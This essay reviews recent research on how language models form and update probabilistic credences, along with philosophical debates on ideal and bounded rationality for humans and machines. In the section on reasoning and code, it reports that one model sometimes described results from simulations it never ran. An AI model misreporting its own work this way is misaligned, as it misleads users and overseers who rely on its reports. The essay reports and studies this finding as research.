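The simplest way to measure a model's credences is to ask for them as numbers. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for the probabilities of related future events, such as whether a film would score 95% or more on a review site. A coherent agent cannot give this a higher probability than a score of 90% or more. When each question came in a separate chat, the answers broke the laws of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and law, which left the model open to a Dutch book. When the questions came in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were incoherent in only three of the 30 scenarios, and Gemma 4 31B's in only one scenario. A model can keep its stated credences consistent if it can see the earlier ones, but it may give different credences in its next conversation.

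A second method uses the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question and reads off the probabilities of "A" and "B". Models tend to favor answers in particular positions, so in *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) asked each question several times with the answers in different positions and combined the results. But these probabilities are about words, and Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a model can put nearly all the probability on one token while the outcome is still in doubt, or spread it over several wordings of the same answer.

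The third method is to train a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts some fact from the numbers inside the language model. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) used probes to work out what models had inferred about their opponents in games. The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers to the same question in four of five comparisons. The exception was the comparison involving a secret word, which required a cruder probe.

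A probe might do the inference itself instead of finding one that the model has already made. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the bare record of the game. It performed nearly as well as the original probe only when the task was to estimate an opponent's strategy, which takes little more than counting past moves. Still, a probe shows only that the information is present in the model, which may not use it.

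Putting a credence into words can also change it. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), a separate program stored the credence and a language model expressed it in a discussion. The paper reports that GPT-5.4 exaggerated in both directions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated mainly on the negative side, and Llama 4 Scout shifted everything downward.

Some tests of stated credences also reveal little about updating. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares the posteriors that GPT-4o and Claude reported with those implied by their own priors and likelihoods. In one experiment, 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 96% of Claude's were infinite, because the models assigned the evidence zero probability under one hypothesis. Bayes' rule then requires certainty whatever the prior was, so the experiment cannot show how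 well the models weigh a prior against moderate evidence.

Anyone who acts on these numbers has reason to care how evidence changes them, whether or not any of them is a belief to which norms of coherence apply.

### Changes of mind that nobody can predict

An agent that follows Bayes' rule cannot predict the direction of its own next change of mind. If it expected its credence to rise, it should have raised it already. In symbols,

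E[new credence | old credence = p] = p,

where E is the average that the agent expects. Statisticians call this the martingale property. It is why the two possible posteriors in the urn game averaged out to the prior.

Researchers can test whether further thinking entrenches a forecaster's existing views, even if they don't know the right answer to any question. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events a credence of 0.8 and then thinks about them further. If 50 credences rise to 0.9 and 50 fall to 0.7, the average is still 0.8. If 75 rise and 25 fall by the same amounts, the average becomes 0.85, and anyone who had noticed the pattern could have predicted the increase. If credences of 0.2 likewise fall to 0.15 on average, the forecaster is becoming more convinced of whatever it already thought.

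He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, call this belief entrenchment and measure it by fitting a straight line:

change in credence = M × old credence + constant.

In the example, the average change is +0.05 at 0.8 and −0.05 at 0.2, so M is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. For an agent with the martingale property, M should be close to zero.

He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two Llama 4 models. The models forecast events, judged controversial opinions from an online forum, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. GPT-4o also scored how confident each step of the reasoning sounded. Its scores agreed fairly well with those of two people (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72).

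When the models reasoned alone, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. When M is 0.103, each step of reasoning widens the gap between a claim that starts at 0.8 and one that starts at 0.3 by about 0.05. Telling the models to think critically barely changed the overall average (0.072, against 0.075 without the instruction). When a model debated forecasts with a copy of itself, no score differed significantly from zero, but those scores were also noisier.

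An agent that never revises its credences gets a perfect score on this test, and so does one that raises every credence by 0.05. An agent that follows Bayes' rule exactly can still fail if it starts out underconfident. For example, if events it gives a credence of 0.8 happen 95% of the time, good evidence will raise those credences on average.

The forecasting results count against this innocent explanation, because underconfident agents should become more accurate as they move toward the extremes. But He and colleagues found that setups with M further from zero had worse Brier scores. With solitary reasoning, an M of zero was associated with slightly better forecasts than always answering 50%, and an M of 0.04 with worse forecasts than that baseline. This is a correlation across setups, and they did not find it for paper reviews. Controversial opinions had no agreed truth to check against,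 so we do not know whether the larger entrenchment there made the models less accurate.

Much of the change in these experiments came from reasoning rather than new observations, so Bayes' rule does not strictly apply. A predictable change of mind is still a fault, and logical inductors also approximately avoid it.

Models have also failed the test in cleaner experiments, which used data with a known structure. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes work from 2024 in which Fabian Falck and colleagues found violations with simulated coin flips and with numbers drawn from a bell curve. According to *Everything Is Prediction*, models' predictions also depend on the order of the examples in a prompt, though a Bayesian would ignore the order if it carried no information.

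### Coins, films and patients

BayesBench compares models with an exact Bayesian reasoner where one exists. Samanta and colleagues tested Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. The models received evidence one piece at a time over a conversation.

The first task was to estimate the bias of a coin from up to 100 flips. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the probability of heads after h heads in t flips is

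(h + 1) / (t + 2),

which is 16/22, or 0.73, after 15 heads in 20 flips. The models' answers usually moved in the right direction, and the larger models distinguished more clearly between coins. The smaller models often stayed too close to one half, while the larger ones often went too far toward 0 or 1.

The overconfidence may come partly from how Samanta and colleagues measured it. They prompted the model to predict the next flip and took the probability of the answer "heads" as its credence. But a model gets the most predictions right by answering "heads" whenever heads is more likely than tails. A model with a credence of 0.73 in heads could therefore have good reason to answer "heads" with a probability near 1.

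In the second task, the model saw 50 film ratings by one user and had to infer which of four types the user was, then predict the user's rating of another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but they did not reliably make better predictions. The models could not fully match the exact Bayesian calculation, because it used the full spread of ratings for each type and they were given only the averages. But a model's predictions could improve when it was asked to assume that its leading guess about the type was right, so it had not been making full use of what it had inferred.

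The third task added speakers whose style distorted the evidence. In one version, patients exaggerated or played down their symptoms, and the model had to classify each case as "emergency", "urgent", "observation" or "routine". The models tended to shift their ratings of the middle cases toward the extremes. They also judged urgency less accurately when they talked with the patient than when they only read the reports. In a similar task about social conflicts, models that talked with one party became biased toward that party.

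These patients' cases have no exact Bayesian answer, so nobody can measure how far the models departed from Bayes' rule. The mistakes still matter because a wrong urgency level could delay treatment.

### What reasoning and code change

Models that calculate before answering do much better, at least when they have all the numbers they need. Filbry and colleagues tested models with two games. In the first, the model had to identify an animal by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. The researchers compared its posterior with the one implied by its own judgments of how well each animal fitted each answer. In the second, ProteinWorld, the model had to identify one of eight invented classes of protein using up to six experiments. The prompt for this game included the prior and every probability distribution, so the correct posterior could be calculated.

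Five open-weight models, including Qwen 2.5 32B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, played without reasoning. Their credences soon diverged from the Bayesian ones. By the end, their credence in the right answer was at least 30 percentage points lower on average than that of a Bayesian program that chose its own questions or experiments.

The 30-point loss is a loss of credence in the truth, though Filbry and colleagues describe it as a loss of success. The newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little credence. A scientist who needs only the leading candidate would therefore lose less than the 30 points suggest, but one who stops experimenting at a credence of 0.95 might stop too early or run unnecessary experiments. In the animal game, some of the weaker models ended with almost no credence in the right answer, which is a failure for any purpose.

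The three newest models could also reason before answering, and all three improved when they did. Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian program on the proteins, and its updates in the animal game were mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The remaining errors with proteins were arithmetic mistakes. The models often rechecked a correct posterior for thousands of tokens, which would be a poor use of a limited thinking budget.

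In a harder version of ProteinWorld, no formula could give the likelihoods exactly. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized that it needed a simulation but could not run one, and it sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote a suitable simulation and came close to the exact Bayesian in both its credences and its choice of experiments.

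These results show that a model can apply Bayes' rule to a problem already written out for it. Outside such games, evidence rarely comes with stated likelihoods. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, evidence from trials held at London's central criminal court between 1674 and 1913. Without instructions on how to update, the larger models' credences in guilt correlated moderately with approximate Bayesian posteriors, and the order of the evidence had a limited effect on their verdicts. The comparison with Bayesian posteriors is rough because another model judged the strength of each piece of evidence.

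Cheng and colleagues also put other updating rules into the prompt, such as one that keeps each new credence closer to the prior than Bayes' rule would. The large models could follow these rules fairly well, but the small ones could not. A designer can therefore partly choose a large model's updating rule through the prompt.

More capable models sometimes change their beliefs less than weaker models do on the same evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures how far models moved toward the truth after 16 pieces of scientific evidence. Claude Opus 5 moved the least, enough to take a credence of 50% to about 58%, and Qwen3 without thinking moved the most, enough to take it to about 73%. Moving further is not necessarily better, because the right distance depends on how strong the evidence was.

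### Long games, and the price of a departure

Sobotka and colleagues studied belief updating over many rounds in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played a simple two-action game against an opponent with a fixed strategy, a 20-card version of poker, and The Chameleon, in which players give one-word clues about a secret word that one of them does not know. In the two-action game, the models could answer only with the letter of their action, so they could not reason in writing.

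Suppose one type of opponent plays A 80% of the time and another type 40%. Each time the opponent plays A, the odds that it is the first type rather than the second should double. Sobotka and colleagues calculated the correlation between these ideal changes and the actual changes in the models' credences, both on a logarithmic scale. They adapted this measure from *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025).

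The credences found by probes started closer to the Bayesian standard than the stated ones, but both got worse over time. For the probe credences, their correlation with it fell to less than half its starting value by round 10 of the two-action game and by the third turn of the other two games. Llama 3.1's updates were about the right size early in the two-action game but too small later.

Some of this decline may be harmless. Doubling the odds raises a credence of 0.50 to 0.67, but one of 0.98 only to 0.99. Missing either change is an equally large departure from Bayes' rule in log odds, but missing the second will rarely affect what the agent does. The danger is greater if the opponent can change strategy, because an agent that has almost stopped updating will be slow to notice.

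In the two-action game, the models lost far more by failing to act on their inferences than by inferring poorly. In about 95% of games, the model would have earned more by choosing the best action for the credences that a probe found. Llama 3.1's play covered only 34% of the distance from random choice to the best possible play, and acting on its probed credences would have closed 96% of the remaining gap. Better updating could therefore have gained it very little unless it also acted on the results.

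Telling the models their probed credences changed what they did but did not consistently raise their payoffs. The models also tended to favor one of the two letters used to label the actions, whichever action it stood for.

Incoherent credences, however, do not have to lead to bad actions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) notes that an agent can sincerely act on credences that break the laws of probability. How much harm incoherence does depends on how people use the answers. A user who asks a model one question is not harmed if the model would have given a conflicting answer to a related question in another chat, but such conflicts could seriously damage the results of a program that pools answers from hundreds of chats.

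### Learning from a Bayesian's guesses

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a failure that clearly hurts performance. A model acts as a travel assistant for five rounds. In each round it recommends one of three flights, which differ in price, duration, departure time and number of stops, and then learns which one the user preferred. The user has one of five levels of preference for each feature, from strongly preferring high values to strongly preferring low ones. Excluding the user with no preference on any feature leaves 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users.

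With so few possibilities, an ordinary program can apply Bayes' rule exactly. It recommended the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Most of the eight language models barely improved after the first round. The best, Llama 3 70B, reached 58%, while people reached 47%. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor extending the task to 30 rounds meaningfully improved their results.

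Qiu and colleagues then trained three smaller models on example conversations. In one set of examples, the assistant always recommended the flight the user went on to choose. In the other, it made the Bayesian program's recommendations, including the wrong ones. The table gives accuracy after the last round. Guessing would score 33% on flights and hotels.

| Task | Model | No extra training | Trained on the right answers | Trained on the Bayesian's guesses |
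|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Web shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 66% | 69% |

Models learn better from the Bayesian's guesses than from correct answers because each guess follows from the user's choices so far, and a model can learn that connection. In the first round, nothing in the conversation indicates what the user likes, so a model cannot learn how to arrive at the correct answer.

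All the training examples were about flights, so the results for hotels and shopping show that the skill transfers. The shopping task used descriptions of real products, for which an exact Bayesian program would be hard to write. Training directly on shopping examples worked even better.

van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, conclude that models can internalize the core principles of Bayesian inference. That is more than the tests establish. In all of them the model learns someone's tastes from a series of choices, which is much narrower than weighing evidence about a disease or a scientific theory.

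Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to act as users. All the assistants did worse with them than with simulated users, because people's choices did not always match their stated preferences. The untrained models did surprisingly well from the start, since most people like cheap flights, but they did not improve as they were shown more choices. The models trained on the exact Bayesian program's guesses did improve, and ended up more accurate than the program itself. The program's hypotheses all described perfectly consistent users, so none of them was true of an inconsistent one.

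### Inside the trained models

A model might copy a Bayesian's recommendations without having anything like a Bayesian's credences. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, October 2026) investigated this, mainly with Qiu and colleagues' versions of Gemma 2 9B. The model trained on the Bayesian's guesses gave the same recommendation as the exact program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on the right answers. When the first model's recommendation differed from the program's, it gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52% and the program's last choice 17%, so the model's mistakes were usually reasonable.

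Probes could find credences about the user's tastes in both models, more accurately in the one with the Bayesian teacher. To test whether the models used these credences, Tsvilodub and colleagues overwrote part of each model's internal state with the state typical of a particular taste, such as a liking for low prices. If a model used its credences, its recommendation should then change in the same cases as the exact program's. The model with the Bayesian teacher scored 0.77 on this test and the other scored 0.52, where chance is about 0.50.

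They also passed the probed credences to an ordinary program that worked out the best flight. This raised agreement with the exact Bayesian from 84% to 86% for one model and from 69% to 78% for the other. The first model was already making nearly full use of its credences, so its remaining errors came mostly from errors in those credences. The second model had not been using all the information in its credences when it chose flights.

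Bayes' rule gives the same result whether it is applied one round at a time or to all the evidence at once. Tsvilodub and colleagues restricted the flow of information inside the model so that it could use only one of these methods. Agreement fell to 56% when the model had to update round by round and to 68% when it could only combine all the evidence at once. The model seems to rely more on the second method, though not entirely. Relying more on one method does not violate Bayes' rule.

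Both studies trained only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether larger models or reasoning models would benefit from such training. Gemma 4's success with proteins suggests that newer models may need less of it. But the protein game supplied every likelihood, whereas an assistant has to work out what a user's choice of flight reveals about them. The more recent tests of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5 did not involve this training, and none of these studies includes the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

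### A Bayesian controller

A designer could also leave the language model as it is and apply Bayes' rule in the controller. Many AI systems now contain several language models and tools, and the controller decides which to use next and when to stop. Papamarkou and colleagues propose a Bayesian controller in their position paper of May 2026, but leave open whether the models should be Bayesian too.

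Their main reason is that the controller's problem is far smaller. To make a language model fully Bayesian in their sense, its developers would have to maintain credences over the possible values of its billions of parameters, which would take an impractical amount of computation. A controller needs credences only about what affects its decision, such as whether a piece of code will pass its tests. It can treat each model's message as evidence, like a reading from a faulty sensor, even if the model is not Bayesian.

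In their coding example, one model writes a function, another looks for similar code, a checker searches for security problems, and a test program runs the result. After each message, the controller uses tempered updating, which raises the message's likelihood to a power α that reflects the source's reliability. Each source has its own α, which the controller can adjust based on the source's past accuracy.

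Suppose the controller starts with a credence of 0.6 that the code will pass. The checker finds no problem, which happens with 90% of good code and 45% of bad code. With α = 1, the credence rises to 0.75. If two more copies of the same checker agree and the controller treats them as independent, it rises to 0.92. But copies of one checker are likely to miss the same faults. If they always give the same answer, the second and third results add no information, and setting α to 1/3 for each of the three results would correctly give a credence of 0.75.

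The controller then decides whether more evidence is worth paying for. Suppose that releasing bad code costs $100 and that a review by an engineer, who catches every fault, costs $20. If the controller's credence that the code is good is 0.75, releasing it costs $25 on average, so the review is the better choice. A full test would show for certain whether the code is good. The controller could then release the code in 75% of cases and pay for a review in the rest, at an average cost of $5. The test is therefore worth running if it costs less than the $15 it saves.

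Papamarkou and colleagues describe a similar controller for finding the cause of a system failure, with hypotheses such as a memory leak or a change in someone else's software. It would keep consulting specialized models until one cause was likely enough, and call in a human operator if none reached that point.

Papamarkou and colleagues accept the objection that ordinary prompting already works well enough for short tasks where mistakes are easy to correct. They also concede that there is little evidence that the lack of explicit probabilities is what holds current systems back. They expect their approach to have an advantage in longer tasks with higher stakes and more tools, but this is still a prediction, because their examples are sketches without experimental results.

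A controller can also learn good decisions by trial and error, without storing any credences. Papamarkou and colleagues agree that good decisions do not always require credences, but think they are most useful when a system must weigh the resources needed to get more information against the risk of acting without it. Their argument supports Bayesian control for some tasks, which is a weaker claim than their general statement that coherent decisions require it.

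The hardest part is estimating the likelihoods, such as how often a checker approves bad code. An estimate can become outdated when a developer replaces the model behind the checker. If the estimate is wrong, the controller will calculate precisely from a false model. Papamarkou and colleagues recommend checking the likelihoods against outcomes, lowering α when they drift, and handing over to a person when the credence is fragile. Test results provide such outcomes for code, but a discussion of policy options may never produce any.

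Filbry and colleagues doubt that the probability calculation has to happen outside the model. They compared their reasoning models with BED-LLM, a system that fixes much of this calculation externally, and found that the models' own updates led to comparable results. They would still keep an explicit record of the credences so that people can inspect it and the system stays coherent across conversations.

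Qiu and colleagues found some support for dividing the work between a language model and an ordinary program. When the model rated a user's preferences from 1 to 5 and the program then chose a flight, the choices were generally more accurate than when the model chose. This works for flights because a short formula connects preferences to choices. Nobody had such a formula for the web-shopping task, so the trained model had to do the whole job itself.

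## Whether humans and machines answer to one epistemic standard

In Qiu and colleagues' flight task, the exact Bayesian program did better than both people and the best untrained language model. Those who accept this result can still disagree about whether the people and the model fell short of a standard that applied to them or reasoned as well as anyone with their limits should.

### One ideal for every reasoner

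In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, Carr (2022) holds that the norms for an ideal agent, such as updating by Bayes' rule and being certain of every logical truth, also apply to ordinary people, even though they fail to meet them. The usual objection is that nobody has a duty to do the impossible ("ought" implies "can"), and no person can be certain of every logical truth.

Carr answers with an account of "ought" that she takes from linguistics. On this account, someone ought to do whatever ranks highest among the possibilities left open by the circumstances that the speaker treats as fixed. In Carr's example, Kerry ought to return her library books by 6 p.m. But it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, so she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true and use the library's ranking, but only the second treats her distance from the library as fixed.

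On this view, norms of belief work the same way. An agent ought to update by Bayes' rule and so never lose evidence. If it has forgotten some, its credences ought to fit the evidence it remembers. Ideal norms treat no cognitive limits as fixed, so saying that an agent ought to do something implies little more than that doing it is possible in principle. Limits can excuse a reasoner, but they do not change the ranking. A phone and a data center could have different duties under one ranking, just as Kerry and a patron who lives next door to the library do.

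A critic may still object that the ideal is useless, as Amartya Sen did about ideals in political philosophy. He argued that one can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing which mountain is the tallest in the world. Carr replies that only the ideal is free of convention. Suppose someone infers in one step from the basic axioms of arithmetic that every whole number is the sum of four squares. The inference can never lead from truth to falsehood, because the conclusion is a theorem, but most people would call it a lucky guess. Carr follows the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci in explaining that people judge one another's reasoning to know whose word to trust. They can check only a limited number of rules, so they settle on a small shared set, though other sets would have worked equally well. An ideal agent can accept every valid rule, so it does not need a convention to choose among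 them.

If that explanation is right, the human convention depends partly on what people can check. Someone with proof-checking software has less reason to distrust a program that jumps straight to a theorem.

However, the ideal gives a designer little direct help in choosing which program to build. Carr denies that the state closest to the ideal is always the next best. The learner with five memory states supports her view, since it made fewer mistakes when it ignored most opposing flips than when it responded to every flip as a Bayesian would. Carr thinks a full theory of limited reasoners also needs facts about their limits and their conventions.

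### Which limits count

Thorstad describes two ways to disagree with ideal theorists. On a weak reading, ideal and bounded rationality are different kinds of assessment, and both can be correct about the same belief. On a strong reading, there is only one kind of rationality, and it always takes limits into account. We don't have a second notion of rational action that faults people for being unable to lift a five-ton boulder, so there seems to be no reason to have one for thought. He leans toward the strong reading, but most of his arguments work with either.

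The two readings differ over a program that breaks Bayes' rule when no better program could run on the same machine. On the weak reading, the program has a fault by one legitimate measure, though the fault may not be worth mentioning, while on the strong reading it has no fault.

Carr's question of which limits to treat as fixed applies to both readings. People readily excuse a small memory or slow calculation, but not delusional reasoning or an inflated opinion of one's own driving. Yet people can improve their memories with practice, and some biases are as universal as forgetting. She concludes that where to draw the line depends on convention, context or both.

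Thorstad proposes to hold fixed an agent's cognitive architecture, meaning the features of its mind that stay constant over time and across tasks. A person's working memory capacity is part of the architecture, but the beliefs it currently holds are not. Neither is an inflated opinion of one's driving, because the same mind could have reasoned its way to a more accurate one. He accepts that the boundary may be blurred, like the one between excusable and inexcusable ignorance, but thinks it can still be real.

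Language models pose a problem for this proposal. Their weights usually stay the same from task to task after training, so the definition, taken literally, counts all of them as architecture. The models that gave too much influence to recent letters in the counting task would then be no more open to criticism than a slow chip. Thorstad could reply that a learned habit is a process running on the architecture, as it is in people. But a model's knowledge, habits and abilities are all stored in the same weights, and it is not obvious how to separate them.

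His main reason for holding architecture fixed is that an agent cannot change it at the moment of choice. But a designer often can change it. We treat a chip's speed as fixed when we ask how well a program used the chip, but not when we ask which machine to buy. Carr is partly right, then, because the relevant limits vary with the question. This is only a minor problem, since each question can still have a definite answer.

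### What a particular reasoner can do

In *Non-Ideal Epistemic Rationality*, Hughes ties rationality even more closely to the individual. He imagines SuperMind, an agent without limits, who effortlessly proves a theorem that is far beyond Hughes. SuperMind ought to believe the theorem, while Hughes ought to suspend judgment. A large body of evidence might also make rain in Paris exactly 67.745% likely. SuperMind ought to believe that figure, but Hughes can tell only that the chance is between 50% and 80%, so that is what he ought to believe. On his account, it is rational to have a belief about a question if and only if you can hold one in a way that reliably gets the answer right.

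The rule seems to demand too much. A taxi driver on a busy roundabout could work out 9 × 12, but surely he doesn't have to. Hughes therefore applies the rule only to what the driver could do in similar situations while still concentrating on the road. He does not allow a similar excuse for someone who ignores overwhelming evidence that a friend is a murderer because they do not want to believe it. Hughes admits he does not know what separates the two cases. The value of a computation may partly explain the difference, since doing sums on a roundabout takes attention away from driving, while accepting evidence one has already understood takes almost no further work.

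A harder case is Morris, who believes "p and q" but is unable to infer p. It seems irrational for him to suspend judgment on p, but Hughes thinks that people who call him irrational are projecting their own abilities onto him. A community of mathematical geniuses, he argues, could equally call the rest of us irrational for not believing the theorem. Hughes even denies that Morris is less rational than an ideal agent. This is a real disagreement with Carr, who thinks Morris falls short of the ideal, however good his excuse.

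Hughes accepts that an agent need not have a belief if it cannot form a reliable one, but denies that it may hold a belief just because it cannot avoid doing so. Someone whose brain makes confirmation bias unavoidable on certain topics is still irrational when the bias produces a belief. By this standard, a medical program that is short of time may decline to give a diagnosis, but a program built always to give one is not excused when its method is unreliable. This distinction is useful to designers, who can often add a way to answer "unknown" even when they cannot improve the diagnosis. But the theory so far covers only belief, disbelief and suspended judgment, so it gives no basis for choosing between rules for updating credences.

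### OSCAR and the accidents of human thought

The philosopher John Pollock faced this question while building a reasoning program called OSCAR. Philosophers usually test principles of reasoning against their intuitions about examples. Pollock thought this method produced a theory of how people competently reason, much as a grammar describes how they speak. Such a theory includes peculiarities of the human mind.

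Pollock's example concerns two rules of logic. Suppose a lamp is off whenever its battery is dead. Modus ponens takes us from "the battery is dead" to "the lamp is off". Modus tollens takes us from "the lamp is on" to "the battery is not dead". Both rules are valid, but Pollock reports that, according to psychologists, people have only the first as a built-in rule. There would be nothing wrong with building both into a machine. He concluded that artificial intelligence needs a more "generic" concept of rationality than the one philosophers get by studying themselves.

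Hitchcock (1999), in *John L. Pollock's theory of rationality*, considers the objection that a description of how competent humans reason is not a norm. Such a description is like saying that a car turns left when the driver turns the wheel left, which leaves open whether cars should have steering wheels. Evolution does not guarantee that human reasoning is well designed, since it also produced the appendix. The case for evolution also already relies on norms of reasoning, so using evolution to justify those norms would be circular.

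Hitchcock finds a reply in Pollock's other approach, which treats rationality as the solution to the design problem of how an agent can interact with its surroundings so as to stay in existence. Any such agent needs some quick, inflexible routines, because some dangers, such as a hot stove, require a response before reasoning can finish. It also needs slower reasoning that can override those routines. These requirements apply to both people and machines, though the particular rules of inference may differ. The approach weakens the link to human psychology, but its norms apply only to agents that face this design problem, and many programs have no need to preserve themselves.

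In *Rational cognition in Oscar*, Pollock (1999) distinguishes two kinds of artificial agent. "Anthropomorphic" agents, such as OSCAR, help people to think and decide, so their conclusions must be rational by human standards. "Goal-oriented" agents, such as a mail sorter, do a narrowly defined job, and how they do it makes little difference.

Language models are hard to divide this way because the same model may advise a patient and repair software. Helping people also does not always require reasoning as they do. A patient can benefit from an accurate probability even if no person could have calculated it, but when she or her doctor has to check or dispute the answer, she needs reasoning that they can follow. Pollock's own requirement was fairly loose, since he wanted OSCAR to mimic human thought but not necessarily duplicate it.

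### Reasoning as people do, mistakes included

Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *Normative and Descriptive Rationality*, argue that artificial intelligence has turned a description of human reasoning into a norm. They say researchers want machines that reason as people do, which is not always how people should reason. People fear what they cannot predict, and they have to understand a machine to work with it. Robots that look almost human can disturb people, an effect known as the uncanny valley. They think a machine with human-like but flawless reasoning would disturb people in the same way, and would almost certainly fail the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person.

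This argument is weak support for copying human errors. Besold and Uckelman themselves describe the evidence for the uncanny valley as inconsistent. A teacher who never makes an arithmetic mistake can still be easy to follow, so a machine can be intelligible without being wrong. Their claim also applies to only part of the field, since they exempt pocket calculators and translation programs and set aside agents that merely maximize utility as "ethical" rather than rational. That label excludes Russell's tradition, although his definition of bounded optimality is a norm for machines that does not mention people.

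A better example for them is a language model that has completed only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. If people often write a certain falsehood, a good predictor should assign it a high probability. Developers then train most models further, which changes what the models are supposed to do.

### Whether a language model can be irrational

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) asks whether norms of reasoning apply to language models or whether the models are "arational", as toasters are. It argues that the answer depends on a model's training. If a model has learned only to predict text, its internal states are defective when they lead to bad predictions, whether or not they represent the world correctly. They are therefore not beliefs, which are defective when false. Such a model isn't required to be coherent either,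 since the text it learned from is full of contradictions. If developers then reward truthful answers, its internal states can acquire the aim of being true and so become beliefs.

If a model's credences are meant to be accurate, an argument that James Joyce published in 1998 applies to it. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it will not. Its Brier score, which measures inaccuracy, is 0.52 whether or not it rains, while credences of 0.5 in each would score 0.50. Joyce proved, without assuming that the agent is human, that for any credences that violate the probability axioms, there are others that satisfy the axioms and are closer to the truth in every case.

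To apply this to models, Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in p using its possible answers to the question "Is it the case that p?" They divide the total probability of answers that agree by the total probability of answers that agree or disagree. If agreement has a probability of 0.6 and disagreement 0.2, with the rest going to evasive answers, the credence is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. They accept that this definition does not work for a model that can lie.

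The argument depends on whether training gave the model the right aim. As Hofweber and colleagues note, human raters reward what they believe to be true, and they may be wrong. Training also rewards many models for being helpful or concise. And a model that contradicts itself may be failing to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may be correctly predicting text that contains contradictions. To distinguish these cases, Hofweber and colleagues propose training models from scratch on text with a known amount of contradiction.

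Hofweber and colleagues do not think that Bayes' rule applies to language models yet. They argue that models lack perception, so it is unclear what their evidence would be, and that a developer who edits a model's beliefs is not giving it reasons. Their argument seems mistaken about models in use. They count what people learn from others in communication as evidence, and a model in a conversation receives messages, search results and test output. The flight assistant that saw which flight its user chose had evidence about the user's tastes, even though its weights did not change.

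The accuracy argument for coherent credences gives people and machines a common norm, provided they aim at the truth. It does not settle what an agent should do if it lacks the memory or time to make all its credences coherent. Joyce's proof shows that for any incoherent set of credences a more accurate set exists, but finding it may take more computation than the agent can perform.

### Stakes and duties

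Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, ask whether truth is the only thing that matters. Some philosophers think people need more evidence for a belief when a mistake would do more harm, and Ma and Valton extend this idea to programs. Suppose a review of symptoms suggests a 75% chance of flu, and a blood test suggests a 75% chance of prostate cancer. The program might reasonably stop gathering evidence about the flu, but it should require a scan and a biopsy before it is as confident in its cancer estimate.

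The two authors also consider moral harm. COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will offend again, gave a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanors a risk score of 8 and a white man whose record included armed robberies a score of 3. Some philosophers hold that a prejudiced belief can wrong a person even if nobody acts on it or finds out. The two authors disagree about whether the woman's score would have wronged her if nobody had acted on it or found out about it.

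A designer can handle most of these cases without changing how a credence depends on the evidence. The stakes can instead determine how many tests to run and how high a credence must be before anyone acts on it. The cancer example fits this approach, and Ma and Valton favor raising thresholds. Their example of a therapy program does not fit. They suggest that the program might owe it to a patient with low self-esteem to believe, even without evidence, that he can go on to live a happy life. But a doctor who later consulted the program would get the same hopeful estimate and might stop treatment too early. It would be safer for the program to encourage the patient while keeping its credence based on the evidence.

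They also speculate that programs may have more epistemic duties than people do. Epistemologists generally agree that people need not infer everything that follows from their beliefs, because they cannot. A program with more memory and speed might have to infer more of it. Hughes's rule implies the same, since on his view an agent's duties grow with its abilities. But machines' abilities are uneven, and long reasoning takes time and money for them too. If a program can check a prescription against every known drug interaction in a second, it has a duty to do so, while a doctor working from memory does not. That does not mean the program must also think for an hour about each patient's diet.

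### Who said it

Ethical rules for chatbots are now common, and *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) calls for developers to write norms of belief as well. The paper's central example is how a model should treat the source of an argument.

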